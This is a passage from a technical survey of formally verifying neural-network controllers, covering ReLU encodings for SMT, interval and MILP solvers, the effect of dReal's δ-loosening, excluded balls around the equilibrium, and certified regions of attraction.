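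Interval solvers can handle y = max(0, x) directly. If x lies in [L, U], then y lies in [max(0, L), max(0, U)]. Contraction also works backwards, so if other constraints show that y is at least 0.3, then x must be at least 0.3 too. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver built on this encoding, which needs no binary variables. JET splits only the network's inputs, because they determine every other value. This leaves few variables to split in control, where a policy may have four inputs and a hundred neurons. So far, though, JET has been slow. On nine instances of a benchmark with one hidden layer, it found two counterexamples and timed out after five minutes on the other seven. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to loose intervals and to the way JET breaks each weighted sum into three-variable constraints,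 which adds many variables.

### The big-M encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming works with linear inequalities that must all hold at once, so the choice between two cases has to move into a variable. Suppose x is known to lie between L and U, with L ≤ 0 ≤ U, and let z be a binary indicator. ReLU then becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Uz, y ≤ x − L(1 − z).

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake check the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, y = max(0, x) with L ≤ x ≤ U, for each value of the binary variable z in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). If z = 0, then y ≤ Uz and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0. If z = 1, then y ≤ x − L(1 − z) and y ≥ x force y = x, and y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality repeats a bound on x. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the same encoding for the policy in closed loops. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate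 Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that the encoding adds one indicator per hidden neuron, so its size grows linearly with the network.

The bounds must be correct, because a value of U that is too small removes real states from the formula and can lead the solver to "prove" something false. In the discrete-time version of the running example with steps of length 2, take V = |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). From a state between 0.9 and 1, the next state lies between −1.32 and −1.13, so V rises. A designer who knows that the region of interest ends at 1 might set U = 1 for the neurons of V. But when V is applied to the next state, one of its neurons receives an input between 1.13 and 1.32. With U = 1 the inequalities have no solution there, so the solver wrongly reports that no state between 0.9 and 1 violates the Lyapunov condition.

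Wu and colleagues give another reason not to guess the bounds. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a constant larger than 1 gives another Lyapunov function, so the values inside V can be arbitrarily large and no guessed bound is certain to be large enough. They instead compute the bounds layer by layer with interval arithmetic, starting from the range of possible next states. They then take the largest absolute value M among these bounds and use −M and M for every neuron.

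Using a single large M is safe but slows the solver. When branch and bound begins, the MILP solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then allow every y from max(0, x) up to U(x − L)/(U − L), which forms a triangle over the interval [L, U]. For L = −1 and U = 10, the output for an input of 0 can be as high as 0.91 in the relaxed problem. If the encoding uses −10 and 10 instead, the limit rises to 5. The correct output is 0 in both cases, and the solver has to branch more often when the relaxation is looser. With the true bounds, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake add that this is true only if nothing more is known about x. Since x is a weighted sum of other neurons, further inequalities can tighten the problem.

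### Neurons whose phase the bounds settle

Bounds can also make the indicator unnecessary. If L ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the region and y = x. If U ≤ 0, it is inactive and y = 0. Only a neuron with L < 0 < U needs an indicator. *SART* (2026) calls these three cases stable activation, stable suppression and undetermined. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) removes the stable neurons before verification, leaving a smaller network of ordinary linear and ReLU layers that most verification tools can read.

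In the running example, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive for states from 0.1 to 1, so the query needs no case split.

Tighter bounds can show that more neurons are always active or always inactive. Suppose the running example has a third neuron, in a second layer, with input h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, and the state x ranges from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts both h₁ and h₂ in [0, 1], so it bounds the new input only to [−1.5, 0.5], which leaves open whether the neuron can be active. But h₁ + h₂ equals |x|, which is at most 1, so the input never exceeds −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. The triangles prove this because they give h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.

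*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes Planet, a solver that runs small linear programs one layer at a time and uses the resulting bounds in the next layer. Each program takes longer than an interval calculation, but every neuron it shows to be always active or always inactive halves the number of possible activation patterns.

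Shrinking the region also determines the phase of more neurons. In the running example, both neurons are undecided between −1 and 1, but both are fixed on either side of 0. A solver that splits the state space therefore fixes the phase of many neurons as it goes, leaving undecided only those that switch phase inside the current box.

### A real variable in place of the binary one

The equation z(z − 1) = 0 has exactly two real solutions, 0 and 1, so a real variable that satisfies it can replace any 0-or-1 variable. The four big-M inequalities stay as they are. This replacement turns a ReLU network into polynomial equations and inequalities of degree at most two, joined only by "and".

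Some methods need the formula in this form because they do not support whole-number variables. One is sum-of-squares programming, which Wu and colleagues use as a baseline for polynomial systems. It proves an inequality by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, and it accepts polynomial equations and inequalities as side conditions. Others are general numerical optimisers that work only with continuous variables.

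An SMT solver does not need this constraint, because it can use the equivalent "z = 0 or z = 1" and leave the "or" to its SAT solver. The real variable z may also slow down an exact polynomial solver, since every extra variable makes cylindrical algebraic decomposition much slower.

dReal does not need it either. dReal's *Variable Class Reference* lists four types of variable: continuous, integer, binary and Boolean. A binary variable takes a whole-number value from {0, 1}. Continuous is the default, so a user who declares z without a type gets a real number and has to add z(z − 1) = 0 or change the declaration.

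ReLU also has an encoding with no indicator:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

A ReLU y = max(0, x) can be written as y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. The product forces y = 0 or y = x. If y = 0, then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0, and if y = x, then y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0. This encoding needs no extra variable and no bounds on x, so there is no risk of using incorrect bounds. Optimisers call this a complementarity constraint, and *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* mentions it as an alternative to binary variables.

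*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes a related form, y = z·x, where z is 0 or 1. Unless z is already known, this equation alone is too weak, because setting z = 0 lets a neuron output zero when its input is positive. Adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x makes it exact.

### What happens inside an interval solver

Suppose a neuron is undecided and z starts in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts z(z − 1) in [−1, 0], which contains 0, so the solver cannot discard the box. Solving the equation for z gives z = 0/(z − 1), but z − 1 lies in [−1, 0], and dividing by an interval that contains zero gives no information. Under Tsao and Talbot's division rule, for example, the result runs from minus infinity to infinity. A cleverer rule would not help, because 0 and 1 are both solutions, a contraction step must never discard a solution, and the smallest interval that contains both is [0, 1].

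Splitting the interval [0, 1] at 0.5 lets the solver use z(z − 1) = 0 to narrow z to a single value in each half. If z lies in [0, 0.5], then z − 1 lies in [−1, −0.5], which excludes 0, so the solver can divide by it to get z = 0/(z − 1) = 0. If z lies in [0.5, 1], dividing by z gives z − 1 = 0/z = 0, so z = 1. Declaring z as binary has the same effect in dReal, which rounds the lower end of an integer variable's interval up and the upper end down, so [0, 0.5] becomes [0, 0] and [0.5, 1] becomes [1, 1].

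The box split therefore has the same effect as branching on a binary variable in a MILP solver. Bunel and colleagues make the same observation about tools from different traditions, noting that setting an indicator to 0 or 1 is equivalent to choosing the neuron's phase. Rewriting z as a real number does not remove the combinatorial search. With 30 undecided neurons there are still up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and the solver has to examine those that contraction does not rule out.

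Contraction fixes a neuron's indicator z without a split on any box that determines the neuron's phase. Suppose the running example uses L = −1 and U = 1 for both neurons, ignoring the better bounds, and the state ranges from 0.1 to 1. The first neuron's output is at least 0.1 and at most z₁, so z₁ ≥ 0.1. Since z₁ must be 0 or 1, it is 1. For the second neuron, 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ −x + 1 − z₂ gives z₂ ≤ 0.9, so z₂ = 0.

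With the big-M encoding, dReal can take many splits to reach the indicator variables in the boxes that remain. Its branching function looks at the variables in constraints it has not yet settled and splits the one with the widest interval. An indicator's interval is never wider than 1, so if the neuron's input x ranges over [−100, 100], dReal has to halve that interval eight times, down to a width of 0.78, before the indicator becomes the widest variable. A MILP solver branches on the indicators directly, since only those need branching, so the big-M encoding suits it better than dReal. With the "or" encoding, dReal's SAT solver chooses the neuron's case before any box exists.

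### What δ = 0.001 does to each encoding

With its default δ of 0.001, dReal loosens z(z − 1) = 0 to |z(z − 1)| ≤ 0.001, so z can lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.001, or from about 0.999 to 1. The big-M inequality y ≤ Uz multiplies this error by U, so with U = 100 an inactive neuron can output about 0.1 instead of 0.

In the running example, this is enough to produce a false violation. At the state x = 0.1, the correct action is −0.2 and V' is −0.02. If the second neuron is encoded with bounds of −100 and 100 and leaks 0.1, its weight of 2 adds 0.2 to the action, which cancels the policy's action. V' is then 2 × 0.1 × sin 0.1, about +0.02. The loosened formula has such solutions for every state from 0.1 to about 0.2, so the solver may return δ-sat even though the policy satisfies the property. Without the encoding, 2x(sin x − 2x) ≥ 0 has no loosened solution in the range, because V' is at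 most −0.02.

A solver will not necessarily return such a point. If it splits the interval for z at 0.5 and then contracts, z becomes exactly 0 and the leak disappears. But dReal's guarantee does not rule out the point, and a numerical optimiser that accepts any solution within 0.001 of each equation may well return it.

The leak cannot cause a false proof, because an unsat result means that the original formula is unsatisfiable. In this respect, loosening is much less dangerous than a wrong bound, which changes the original formula itself.

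The other encodings also allow errors, of different sizes. For y = max(0, x), the loosened equation lets y be off by at most δ. For y(y − x) = 0, the error is largest at the kink, x = 0, where the loosened equation is y² ≤ 0.001 and y can reach 0.032. At x = −1, y can reach only 0.001. The table gives the largest possible error in a single neuron's output, including the slack in the inequalities.

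| Encoding | Extra variable | Needs L and U | Largest error at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" of two cases | none | no | 0.002 |
| y = max(0, x) | none | no | 0.001 |
| Big-M, z declared as binary | z | yes | 0.001 |
| Big-M, z(z − 1) = 0, bounds ±100 | z | yes | 0.101 |
| Big-M, z(z − 1) = 0, bounds ±1 | z | yes | 0.002 |
| y(y − x) = 0 | none | no | 0.032 |

Each neuron's error is multiplied by the weights that follow it, and the results add up across neurons, so a small error per neuron can still matter in a wide network.

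Tight bounds are the best remedy. With bounds of ±1, the second neuron leaks at most 0.002, and V' at x = 0.1 stays near −0.019. Tight bounds also help the solver in other ways.

Rescaling the constraint takes almost no extra work and reduces this error. The equation 1000·z(z − 1) = 0 has the same two solutions as z(z − 1) = 0, but loosening it by 0.001 lets z stray from them by only about a millionth. With U = 100, the resulting error is about 0.0001.

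Lowering δ for the whole formula also works, but it proportionally shrinks the boxes at which the solver may stop. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.00001 can require about seven more halvings of each variable.

Whichever encoding is used, running the actual network on a reported counterexample immediately shows whether it is real or an artifact of the encoding. JET routinely evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box and reports a counterexample only if that point violates the property.

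MILP solvers have a similar weakness. According to Gurobi, its binary variables often take values that are not exactly 0 or 1. A tolerance parameter controls the size of this deviation, but tightening it can make the problem much slower to solve. A large U also magnifies the deviation here.

### Smooth activations

Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh need no cases, indicators or bounds, because each is a single formula for all x. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and tanh is the sigmoid stretched and shifted to run from −1 to 1. A tanh neuron is encoded as the equation y = tanh x. Both functions are increasing, so interval arithmetic is exact for a single neuron. For tanh, if x lies in [L, U], then y lies in [tanh L, tanh U], and inverting the function converts bounds on y into bounds on x.

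The one-neuron policy u = −2·tanh x is an easy case for the plant of the running example. A violation between 0.1 and 1 requires 2·tanh x ≤ sin x. Since sin x is at most 0.8415 on this interval, tanh x is at most 0.4207 and x at most 0.449. Repeating the step lowers the limit on x to 0.220, then 0.110, then 0.055, which is below 0.1, so the box is empty. This takes four contractions, the same number as for the ReLU policy.

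The inverse gives the solver less information about x when a neuron saturates. If y is known to be between 0.999 and 1, the solver can infer only that x is at least 3.8.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used dReal this way on two networks chained together. The first drew a 16 × 16 image of a road from a car's distance to the lane marker and its angle to the road, and the second estimated the distance from the image. A C++ library wrote the chain's 128 ReLU, 256 sigmoid and 64 tanh neurons as a single formula for dReal. The property was that the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance. They divided the space of the two input variables into 400 cells and gave dReal each cell separately, first testing the centre of each cell to catch easy failures. Splitting on inputs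 suits this problem because the formula has hundreds of neurons but only two free inputs.

A drawback of smooth neurons is that they stay non-linear however tightly their inputs are bounded. Consider ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are active, so the expression simplifies to exactly 1. With tanh in place of ReLU, the terms don't cancel, and interval arithmetic bounds the difference between −0.20 and 1.00, although its true range is 0.03 to 0.76. The solver can narrow the gap only by splitting x, and a network with many such pairs needs many splits. In a small enough box, a ReLU policy becomes a linear function of the state, so only the plant's part of the formula is still non-linear.

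## What a solver's answer proves about stability

For the running example, an unsat answer proves that V' is negative at every state from 0.1 to 1 and, by symmetry, from −1 to −0.1. To conclude that the system x' = sin x − 2x returns to zero after a disturbance, an engineer also has to deal with the states closer to zero than 0.1, show that the trajectory never leaves the checked region, and have reason to believe that the equations in the formula describe the real system.

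### Why the query cannot include the equilibrium

Replacing the lower limit of 0.1 with the condition x ≠ 0 does not work, because the query loosened by δ then has a solution for every δ and every closed loop, even a stable one. V' is zero at the equilibrium, so the violation V' ≥ 0 holds there, and only x ≠ 0 excludes that point. Loosening turns the x > 0 part of that condition into x > −δ, which 0 satisfies.

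States near zero cause the same problem, as in the query that started at x = 0.01. With δ = 0.001, every state within 0.022 of zero counts as a violation. Making δ a hundred times smaller shrinks this distance only tenfold.

On a box [0, b], interval arithmetic puts sin x − 2x between −2b and sin b, so its upper bound on V' is 2b·sin b. That is positive for every b in (0, 1], so the solver can never discard a box that starts at 0. It can halve [0, 1] and discard [0.5, 1], but [0, 0.5] remains, then [0, 0.25], and so on. Contraction does not help either. It emptied the earlier box only because the upper limit on x fell below the lower limit of 0.1. With a lower limit of 0, the upper limit keeps halving but never falls below 0. The solver eventually stops at a tiny box and returns δ-sat.

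### Cutting out a ball

The usual remedy, which the running example already uses, is to exclude a ball of radius ε. Chang and colleagues justify this because disturbances of that size are physically insignificant, and they choose δ much smaller than ε to avoid spurious counterexamples. In the running example, 2ε² has to exceed δ. With δ = 0.001, a radius of 0.1 is easily large enough and a radius of 0.02 is too small.

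An unsat answer then proves that the state arrives in the ball. Outside it V' is at most −0.02, V starts at 1 or less, and V is 0.01 at the ball's edge, so the trip takes at most 50 units of time. (It really takes about 2.2.) The answer implies nothing about what happens next. Consider a policy with four neurons:

u = −4·ReLU(x − 0.05) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 4·ReLU(−x − 0.05) − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.1).

For |x| ≥ 0.1 this policy equals −2x, as before, so the query is still unsat. For |x| ≤ 0.05 the policy outputs zero, and the state drifts away from the equilibrium and settles at about 0.067 or −0.067. That may be acceptable in some applications, but the system is not asymptotically stable. The query cannot detect this because it covers only |x| ≥ 0.1.

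In this example the state at least stays in the ball. With more variables it may not, because a ball is usually not a sublevel set of V (the set of all states with V at most some constant c). For example, suppose V = x² + 100y² and the ball has radius 0.1. V reaches 1 on the ball's edge, at (0, 0.1), and the set where V ≤ 1 extends to (1, 0). A trajectory could leave the ball at (0, 0.1) and travel almost to (1, 0), ten times further from the origin, while V decreases the whole way.

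Suppose V is larger everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin than anywhere inside a ball of radius 0.1, and V decreases along trajectories everywhere outside the smaller ball. Then a trajectory that starts in the smaller ball can never leave the larger one. V = x² meets the first condition, since it is at least 0.04 outside the larger ball and at most 0.01 inside the smaller one. This guarantee is a continuous-time form of "ε-stability", which allows any behaviour at distances below ε. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) shows that ε-stability is a special case of a general notion of stability, so the usual proof rules apply.

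### What ε-stability guarantees in discrete time

Wu and colleagues worked out what the excluded ball costs for discrete-time systems. They measure distance by the largest coordinate, so their "ball" is a cube. They call V and a policy π ε-stable in a region R if V(0) = 0 and, at every state of R outside the ball,

- V is positive, and
- V falls by more than some fixed ζ > 0 in one step.

Their theorem needs further assumptions. R must be closed and bounded. The plant, the policy and V must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a constant (L_f, L_π and L_V respectively) times the change in the input. One step from any state of R with V ≤ ρ must land in R. Finally, the policy's action at the origin must be within c₁ε of the action that holds the plant still. A trajectory that starts in R with V ≤ ρ then has three properties:

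1. It enters the ball after finitely many steps.
2. From some step on, V stays at or below c₂ε, and the trajectory keeps returning to the ball. This requires that c₂ε be less than ρ and that a ball of radius c₂ε fit inside R.
3. For any distance η, however small, some ε is small enough that the trajectory eventually stays within η of the origin.

The first part holds because if the state stayed outside the ball for V(x₀)/ζ steps, V would drop below zero, which the first condition forbids. For the second part, the Lipschitz constants limit how far one step can carry the state out of the ball, which gives c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁).

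The running example with steps of length 0.1 and V = |x| shows how loose these guarantees are. V falls by more than 0.01 per step outside a ball of radius 0.1, so a trajectory that starts near 1 must reach the ball within 100 steps, but it takes only 22. The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 2 and c₁ = 0, so c₂ = 2.4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the state eventually stays within 0.24 of zero, but the state converges to zero.

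For policies that react strongly, the second part of the theorem may guarantee nothing. One of the four test systems of Wu and colleagues is a cart that balances a pole, with ε = 0.1 and a region that extends to 1 in every coordinate. Training started from a linear policy with L_π = 48.5, the sum of its gains. Since L_f is at least 1, c₂ε is at least 4.8, which is far outside the region, so for a policy like this one the theorem guarantees only arrival. The trained policy has a different L_π, and a direct query about where one step from the ball can land would give a much better bound than c₂ε, which multiplies worst cases together.

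The third part holds V and the policy fixed while ε shrinks, so it helps only if the same pair passes the solver's check at the smaller ε. Passing at ε = 0.1 does not imply passing at 0.01. Wu and colleagues describe the ball in their planar drone experiment as 0.0001% of the region, but that is its share of six-dimensional volume, and the ball still spans a tenth of the region in each coordinate.

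### Covering the ball with a linear approximation

A different argument can prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) use the fact that a smooth system is almost linear near its equilibrium. They write the closed loop as x' = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of first derivatives at the origin and g is the remainder, whose first derivatives are all zero there. The method requires the linear part x' = Ax to be stable.

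For a stable linear system, finding a Lyapunov function is routine. Pick a positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. Then xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the linear part, and along the full system its rate of change is

−xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. If the second is at most r‖x‖² for some r < λ, the sum is negative everywhere except at the origin.

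The remaining task is to prove 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² on some ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c. Given directly to dReal, this inequality brings back the old problem, since both sides are zero at the origin. *LyZNet* (2024), which describes a Python tool for learning and verifying neural Lyapunov functions, notes that dReal then returns a counterexample close to the origin. The way out is the mean value theorem. Because g(0) = 0, the size of Pg(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest value of ‖P·Dg‖ on the line from the origin to x, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. It is therefore enough to check that

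2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout the ellipsoid. The factor ‖x‖² has disappeared. At the origin the inequality reads 0 ≤ r, which leaves room for δ, and for any r > 0 some ellipsoid is small enough to pass.

In the running example, x' = sin x − 2x gives A = −1 and g(x) = sin x − x. With Q = 1, the equation for P is −2P = −1, so P = 1/2. The derivative of g is cos x − 1, so the condition to check is 1 − cos x ≤ r. On the excluded ball, where |x| ≤ 0.1, 1 − cos x never exceeds 0.005, so the condition holds for r = 0.01 even after loosening by 0.001. Hence x²/2 decreases along trajectories everywhere in the ball except at zero, and every trajectory that enters the ball converges to zero. The solver had already shown that every trajectory starting between −1 and 1 enters the ball, so the policy stabilises the plant from every state in that interval.

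The four-neuron policy is unstable at zero, and it fails this check. Near zero its closed loop is x' = sin x, so A = +1 and no positive P solves the equation.

The running example is unusually easy, because the linear argument with r = 0.5 would cover the whole range by itself. On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, Liu and colleagues verified the condition with r = 0.9999 and c = 0.29, which gives an ellipse with an area of about 0.8 in a box with an area of 35. They then trained a neural Lyapunov function W for the region outside the ellipse. They used dReal to check that W decreases wherever its value is between two levels c₁ and c₂, and that the set W ≤ c₁ lies inside the ellipse. With the best network, the certified region covered 96% of the true domain of attraction.

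The cut-out ball has to fit inside the area that the linear argument covers, and the margin can be small. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses dReal to check everything outside a ball of radius σ, and a quadratic function covers the inside if σ is below a computed threshold. For a controlled Lorenz system, the radius was 0.1 and the threshold was 0.83. For a magnet that levitates an iron ball, the figures were 0.04 and 0.062. The threshold depends on the largest second derivatives of the closed loop inside the ball, which the paper estimates from densely sampled points. A sampled maximum can be lower than the true one but never higher, so this step is not a proof, although the rest of the argument is. In the magnet example, the conclusion would still hold if the true maximum were up to about 50% higher than the estimate. Interval arithmetic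 could supply a true upper bound.

The method does not apply to two kinds of closed loop. In the first, the ReLU policy has a kink at the equilibrium, so the matrix A does not exist. The running example has an A only because its two weights are equal. With weights of 2 and 3, the slope would differ on the two sides of zero. In the second, A exists but does not determine whether the system is stable. For example, x' = −x³ has A = 0, yet it is stable. The function V = x²/2 proves this, since V' = −x⁴.

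*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) handles this second kind. The method applies when terms of a single degree, such as the cubic term here, dominate near the origin and make it stable. It multiplies a simple Lyapunov function for those terms by the exponential of a neural network that is zero at the origin, so every such product is a valid Lyapunov function close enough to the origin. The solver then checks V' divided by V and by the right power of the distance from the origin. For x' = −x³, V' divided by V and by x² is −2 everywhere except at the origin, so the margin no longer vanishes near it. Liu certified two planar systems this way, one of them with a cubic core that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A ten-variable system passed a test at about a million sampled states, which Liu labels numerical evidence, not a certificate.

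### From a decreasing V to a region of attraction

Even if V falls everywhere in a box, the box need not be a region of attraction. Take the system

x' = −x + 3y, y' = −y

on the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, with V = x² + 9y². Then V' = −2x² + 6xy − 18y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But at the state (0.9, 0.9) x' is 1.8, so the state moves right and soon crosses the edge at x = 1. V falls throughout, because the drop in y outweighs the rise in x.

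The solver has checked nothing outside the box. Suppose we add the term 5·ReLU(x − 1) to x' in the plant. This term is zero inside the box, so all the queries have the same answers, but the trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) now diverges to infinity.

The argument holds on a sublevel set V ≤ c that lies inside the box. A trajectory can't leave this set, because it would have to cross the boundary with V rising, and V only falls. V therefore keeps falling until the state reaches the equilibrium (or the excluded ball, if no separate proof covers it). Checking that the set lies inside the box takes one more quick query, which looks for a state on the edge of the box with V ≤ c. In this example V is at least 1 on the edge, so every c below 1 passes, and the certified region is the inside of the ellipse x² + 9y² = 1. It covers about a quarter of the box.

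Plots often show the set where V falls next to the certified set. For the levitation example, Hu and colleagues observe that V falls on a larger set than any sublevel set in the box, and take this as a sign that the controller's real region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That may be true, but the plot is weak evidence for it, since the point (0.9, 0.9) also lies in a set where V falls.

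### Why discrete time needs another check

Checking V on the edge of the box is enough for a continuous trajectory, which has to pass through the edge to leave, but a discrete trajectory can jump over it. Suppose the running example acts in steps of length 2, and the policy's second weight is 1.5 instead of 2, so that u = −1.5x for negative x. Suppose also that V = x for positive x and V = −x/2 for negative x, which two ReLU neurons can compute. V falls at every step from every nonzero state in [−1, 1]. But from x = 0.9 the next state is −1.13, which is outside the region, even though V drops from 0.9 to 0.57.

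A neural V can take low values beyond the region's edge, where it was not trained, so a low V does not show that the next state is still inside. Wu and colleagues solve this by computing the furthest distance B that one step from the region can reach, then finding the smallest value of V in the band between the region's edge and B. Any level ρ below that minimum is safe. If a step from a state with V ≤ ρ landed in the band, V would have to be below ρ there, but V is above ρ everywhere in the band. In the example, the band runs from 1 to 1.32 on both sides, V is smallest at −1, where it is 0.5, and the certified region runs from just above −1 to just below 0.5.

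This argument relies on V decreasing at every step, which nobody has shown inside the excluded ball. Wu and colleagues therefore also require the region to extend at least L_f · max(1, L_π + 1) · ε from the origin, so that one step from the ball cannot leave the region. The starting policy for the cart and pole fails this condition, because the required distance is at least 4.9 and the region extends only to 1. Here too, a direct query could replace the crude constant by checking whether a step from the ball can leave the region.

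### What stays unproved

Every result so far is about the equations in the formula, which may leave out things that matter, such as what happens between time steps. Wu and colleagues, for example, verify discretised versions of continuous systems, with 0.05 seconds between updates. The discrete-time version of the running example treats the state's speed as constant during each step. With steps of length h = 0.1, it moves the state from 1 to 0.884, while the real plant, with the action held constant, moves to 0.881. This difference is harmless, but with h = 1.5 the real plant is unstable even though the recurrence still passes every check with V = |x|, so a solver can correctly prove the recurrence stable. In the real plant, sin x keeps changing while the action stays fixed. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by 2 − e^1.5, about −2.5, so the state switches sides and moves further from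 the equilibrium.

Delay has a similar effect. If the policy in continuous time acts on the state from τ time units earlier, the running example remains stable for small τ but loses stability once τ exceeds about 0.6. The query about V' does not include τ, so it returns unsat in both cases.

One can treat such errors as a disturbance and work out how large a disturbance the proof tolerates. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2023) writes the true plant as the model plus an unknown error d, which changes V' by at most the size of the gradient of V times the size of d. If V' stays negative after adding this amount everywhere on the boundary of a sublevel set of V, trajectories cannot leave the set. In the running example, V falls as long as 2|x| − sin|x| is larger than the error. An error of at most 0.05 therefore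 leaves the state within about 0.05 of zero, but not necessarily at zero, and an error above 1.16 can push it past 1. The bound on d has to come from measurements or engineering judgement, because no solver can derive it from the model. Wei and colleagues could run dReal only on a simplified setting because their network had so many parameters.

Hu and colleagues build the uncertainty into the formula. They estimate the plant from measured data, assume a bound on the measurement errors, and require V to fall for every plant consistent with the data. The proof then covers errors in the estimated coefficients, but not a physical effect missing from their list of candidate terms, because they assume the true equations are a combination of terms on that list.

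*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers systems with random noise that fades to zero at the equilibrium, and uses dReal for a local check much like the one above. The resulting sublevel sets guarantee convergence only with a certain probability, because the noise can push the state out of any bounded set.

Finally, the solver's proof covers only the states in the box, even when the property also holds outside it. In the running example, the one-line proof by hand holds for every positive x and, by symmetry, for every negative one, so the policy stabilises the plant from any starting state. The solver's proof covers only the states between −1 and 1. A larger box would extend it but would require more splitting, and no finite box gives the global result. *LyZNet* notes that its conditions can be verified on the whole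 space in rare cases.

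## Measured comparisons with mixed-integer linear programming

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot handle a pendulum's equations directly, but it can handle a slightly looser model of the system that uses straight lines to enclose every curve. Wu and colleagues built a verifier this way for discrete-time systems, then replaced it with dReal and repeated the same training. Their results are probably the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches on neural policies, and MILP did better on every system except the easiest.

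### Straight lines around a curved plant

The query is to find a state outside the excluded ball from which V fails to fall by some fixed amount in one step. With the big-M encoding for the networks, only the equation for the next state is non-linear. Wu and colleagues divide the region into box-shaped cells and find linear lower and upper bounds on the next state in each cell. They replace the equation with two inequalities that allow the next state to lie anywhere between these bounds. Each cell becomes a separate MILP.

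Every real next state satisfies the loosened constraints, so if no cell has a solution, the condition holds for the real plant. If a cell has one, it may be a false alarm, because the loosened plant can reach states that the real plant cannot. Evaluating the true dynamics at that point shows whether it is. After a false alarm, the verifier splits the cell, computes tighter lines and tries again. As with dReal's δ, the looseness can cause false alarms but never false proofs, though only the cells that raised a false alarm need to be split.

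In the running example with time steps of 0.1 and V = |x|, one step changes V by 0.1(sin x − 2x) for x between 0.1 and 1. The sine curve bends downwards on this interval, so its tangent at the midpoint, 0.55, lies above it, which gives sin x ≤ 0.054 + 0.853x. The change in V is then at most 0.1(0.054 − 1.147x), which is negative on the whole interval, so one cell is enough.

A weaker policy, u = −1.1x, also makes V fall at every state in the range, but the same tangent gives the bound 0.1(0.054 − 0.247x), which is positive for x below 0.217. The solver may return x = 0.1 with 0.139 as the value of the sine. This is a false alarm, because the true value is 0.0998, for which V falls. Splitting the cell at 0.55 and drawing a new tangent in the middle of each half changes the bound in the left cell to 0.1(0.011 − 0.152x), which is negative for every x above 0.075. The bound in the right cell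 is also negative, so two cells complete the proof.

Wu and colleagues find the bounding lines in two ways. The cruder method needs only a Lipschitz constant λ. From the plant's value at the lower corner of a cell, the next state can rise or fall by at most λ for each unit moved along each coordinate. This works for any Lipschitz plant but leaves a wide gap between the bounds. The other method uses secants and tangents, and requires the function to be convex or concave along one coordinate and monotone along the others. For a function of a single variable, halving the cell halves the gap between the Lipschitz bounds but reduces the gap between the curve and its tangent to a quarter.

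### What the method gains and what it costs

Linear programming preserves dependencies between variables, which interval arithmetic does not. With three copies of the running example, interval contraction could not exclude a single value. In the discrete-time version of those three copies, with V = |x| + |y| + |z|, the tangent bounds each sine by a linear function of its own variable, so each copy contributes at most 0.1 × (−0.061), and V falls by at least 0.018 in total. One linear program in one cell proves this, and one would also be enough for twelve copies.

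Cells also need to divide only the variables that appear in nonlinear terms. The largest system in the experiments is a planar vertical take-off and landing aircraft (PVTOL), a drone that moves in a vertical plane. It has six state variables, but its two position coordinates enter the equations linearly. Wu and colleagues divided the tilt into steps of 0.25 and the three speeds into steps of 0.5, which gives 512 starting cells for a region from −1 to 1 in every coordinate. For the cart-pole, they divided only the pole's angle and angular speed, into about 400 cells, and for the two smallest systems, only a single angle.

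These savings depend on mathematics that someone has to do by hand for each plant, which dReal does not require. Wu and colleagues broke the cart-pole's equations into six functions, one of them a cosine divided by a constant plus a squared sine, and bounded each separately. For the aircraft they bounded three functions: a variable times a cosine, a variable times a sine, and a product of two variables. They also derived constant bounds on the dynamics, both for each cell, to set the big-M constants, and for the whole region, to find how far the system can move in one step. An error in any of these derivations could lead the solver to "prove" something false.

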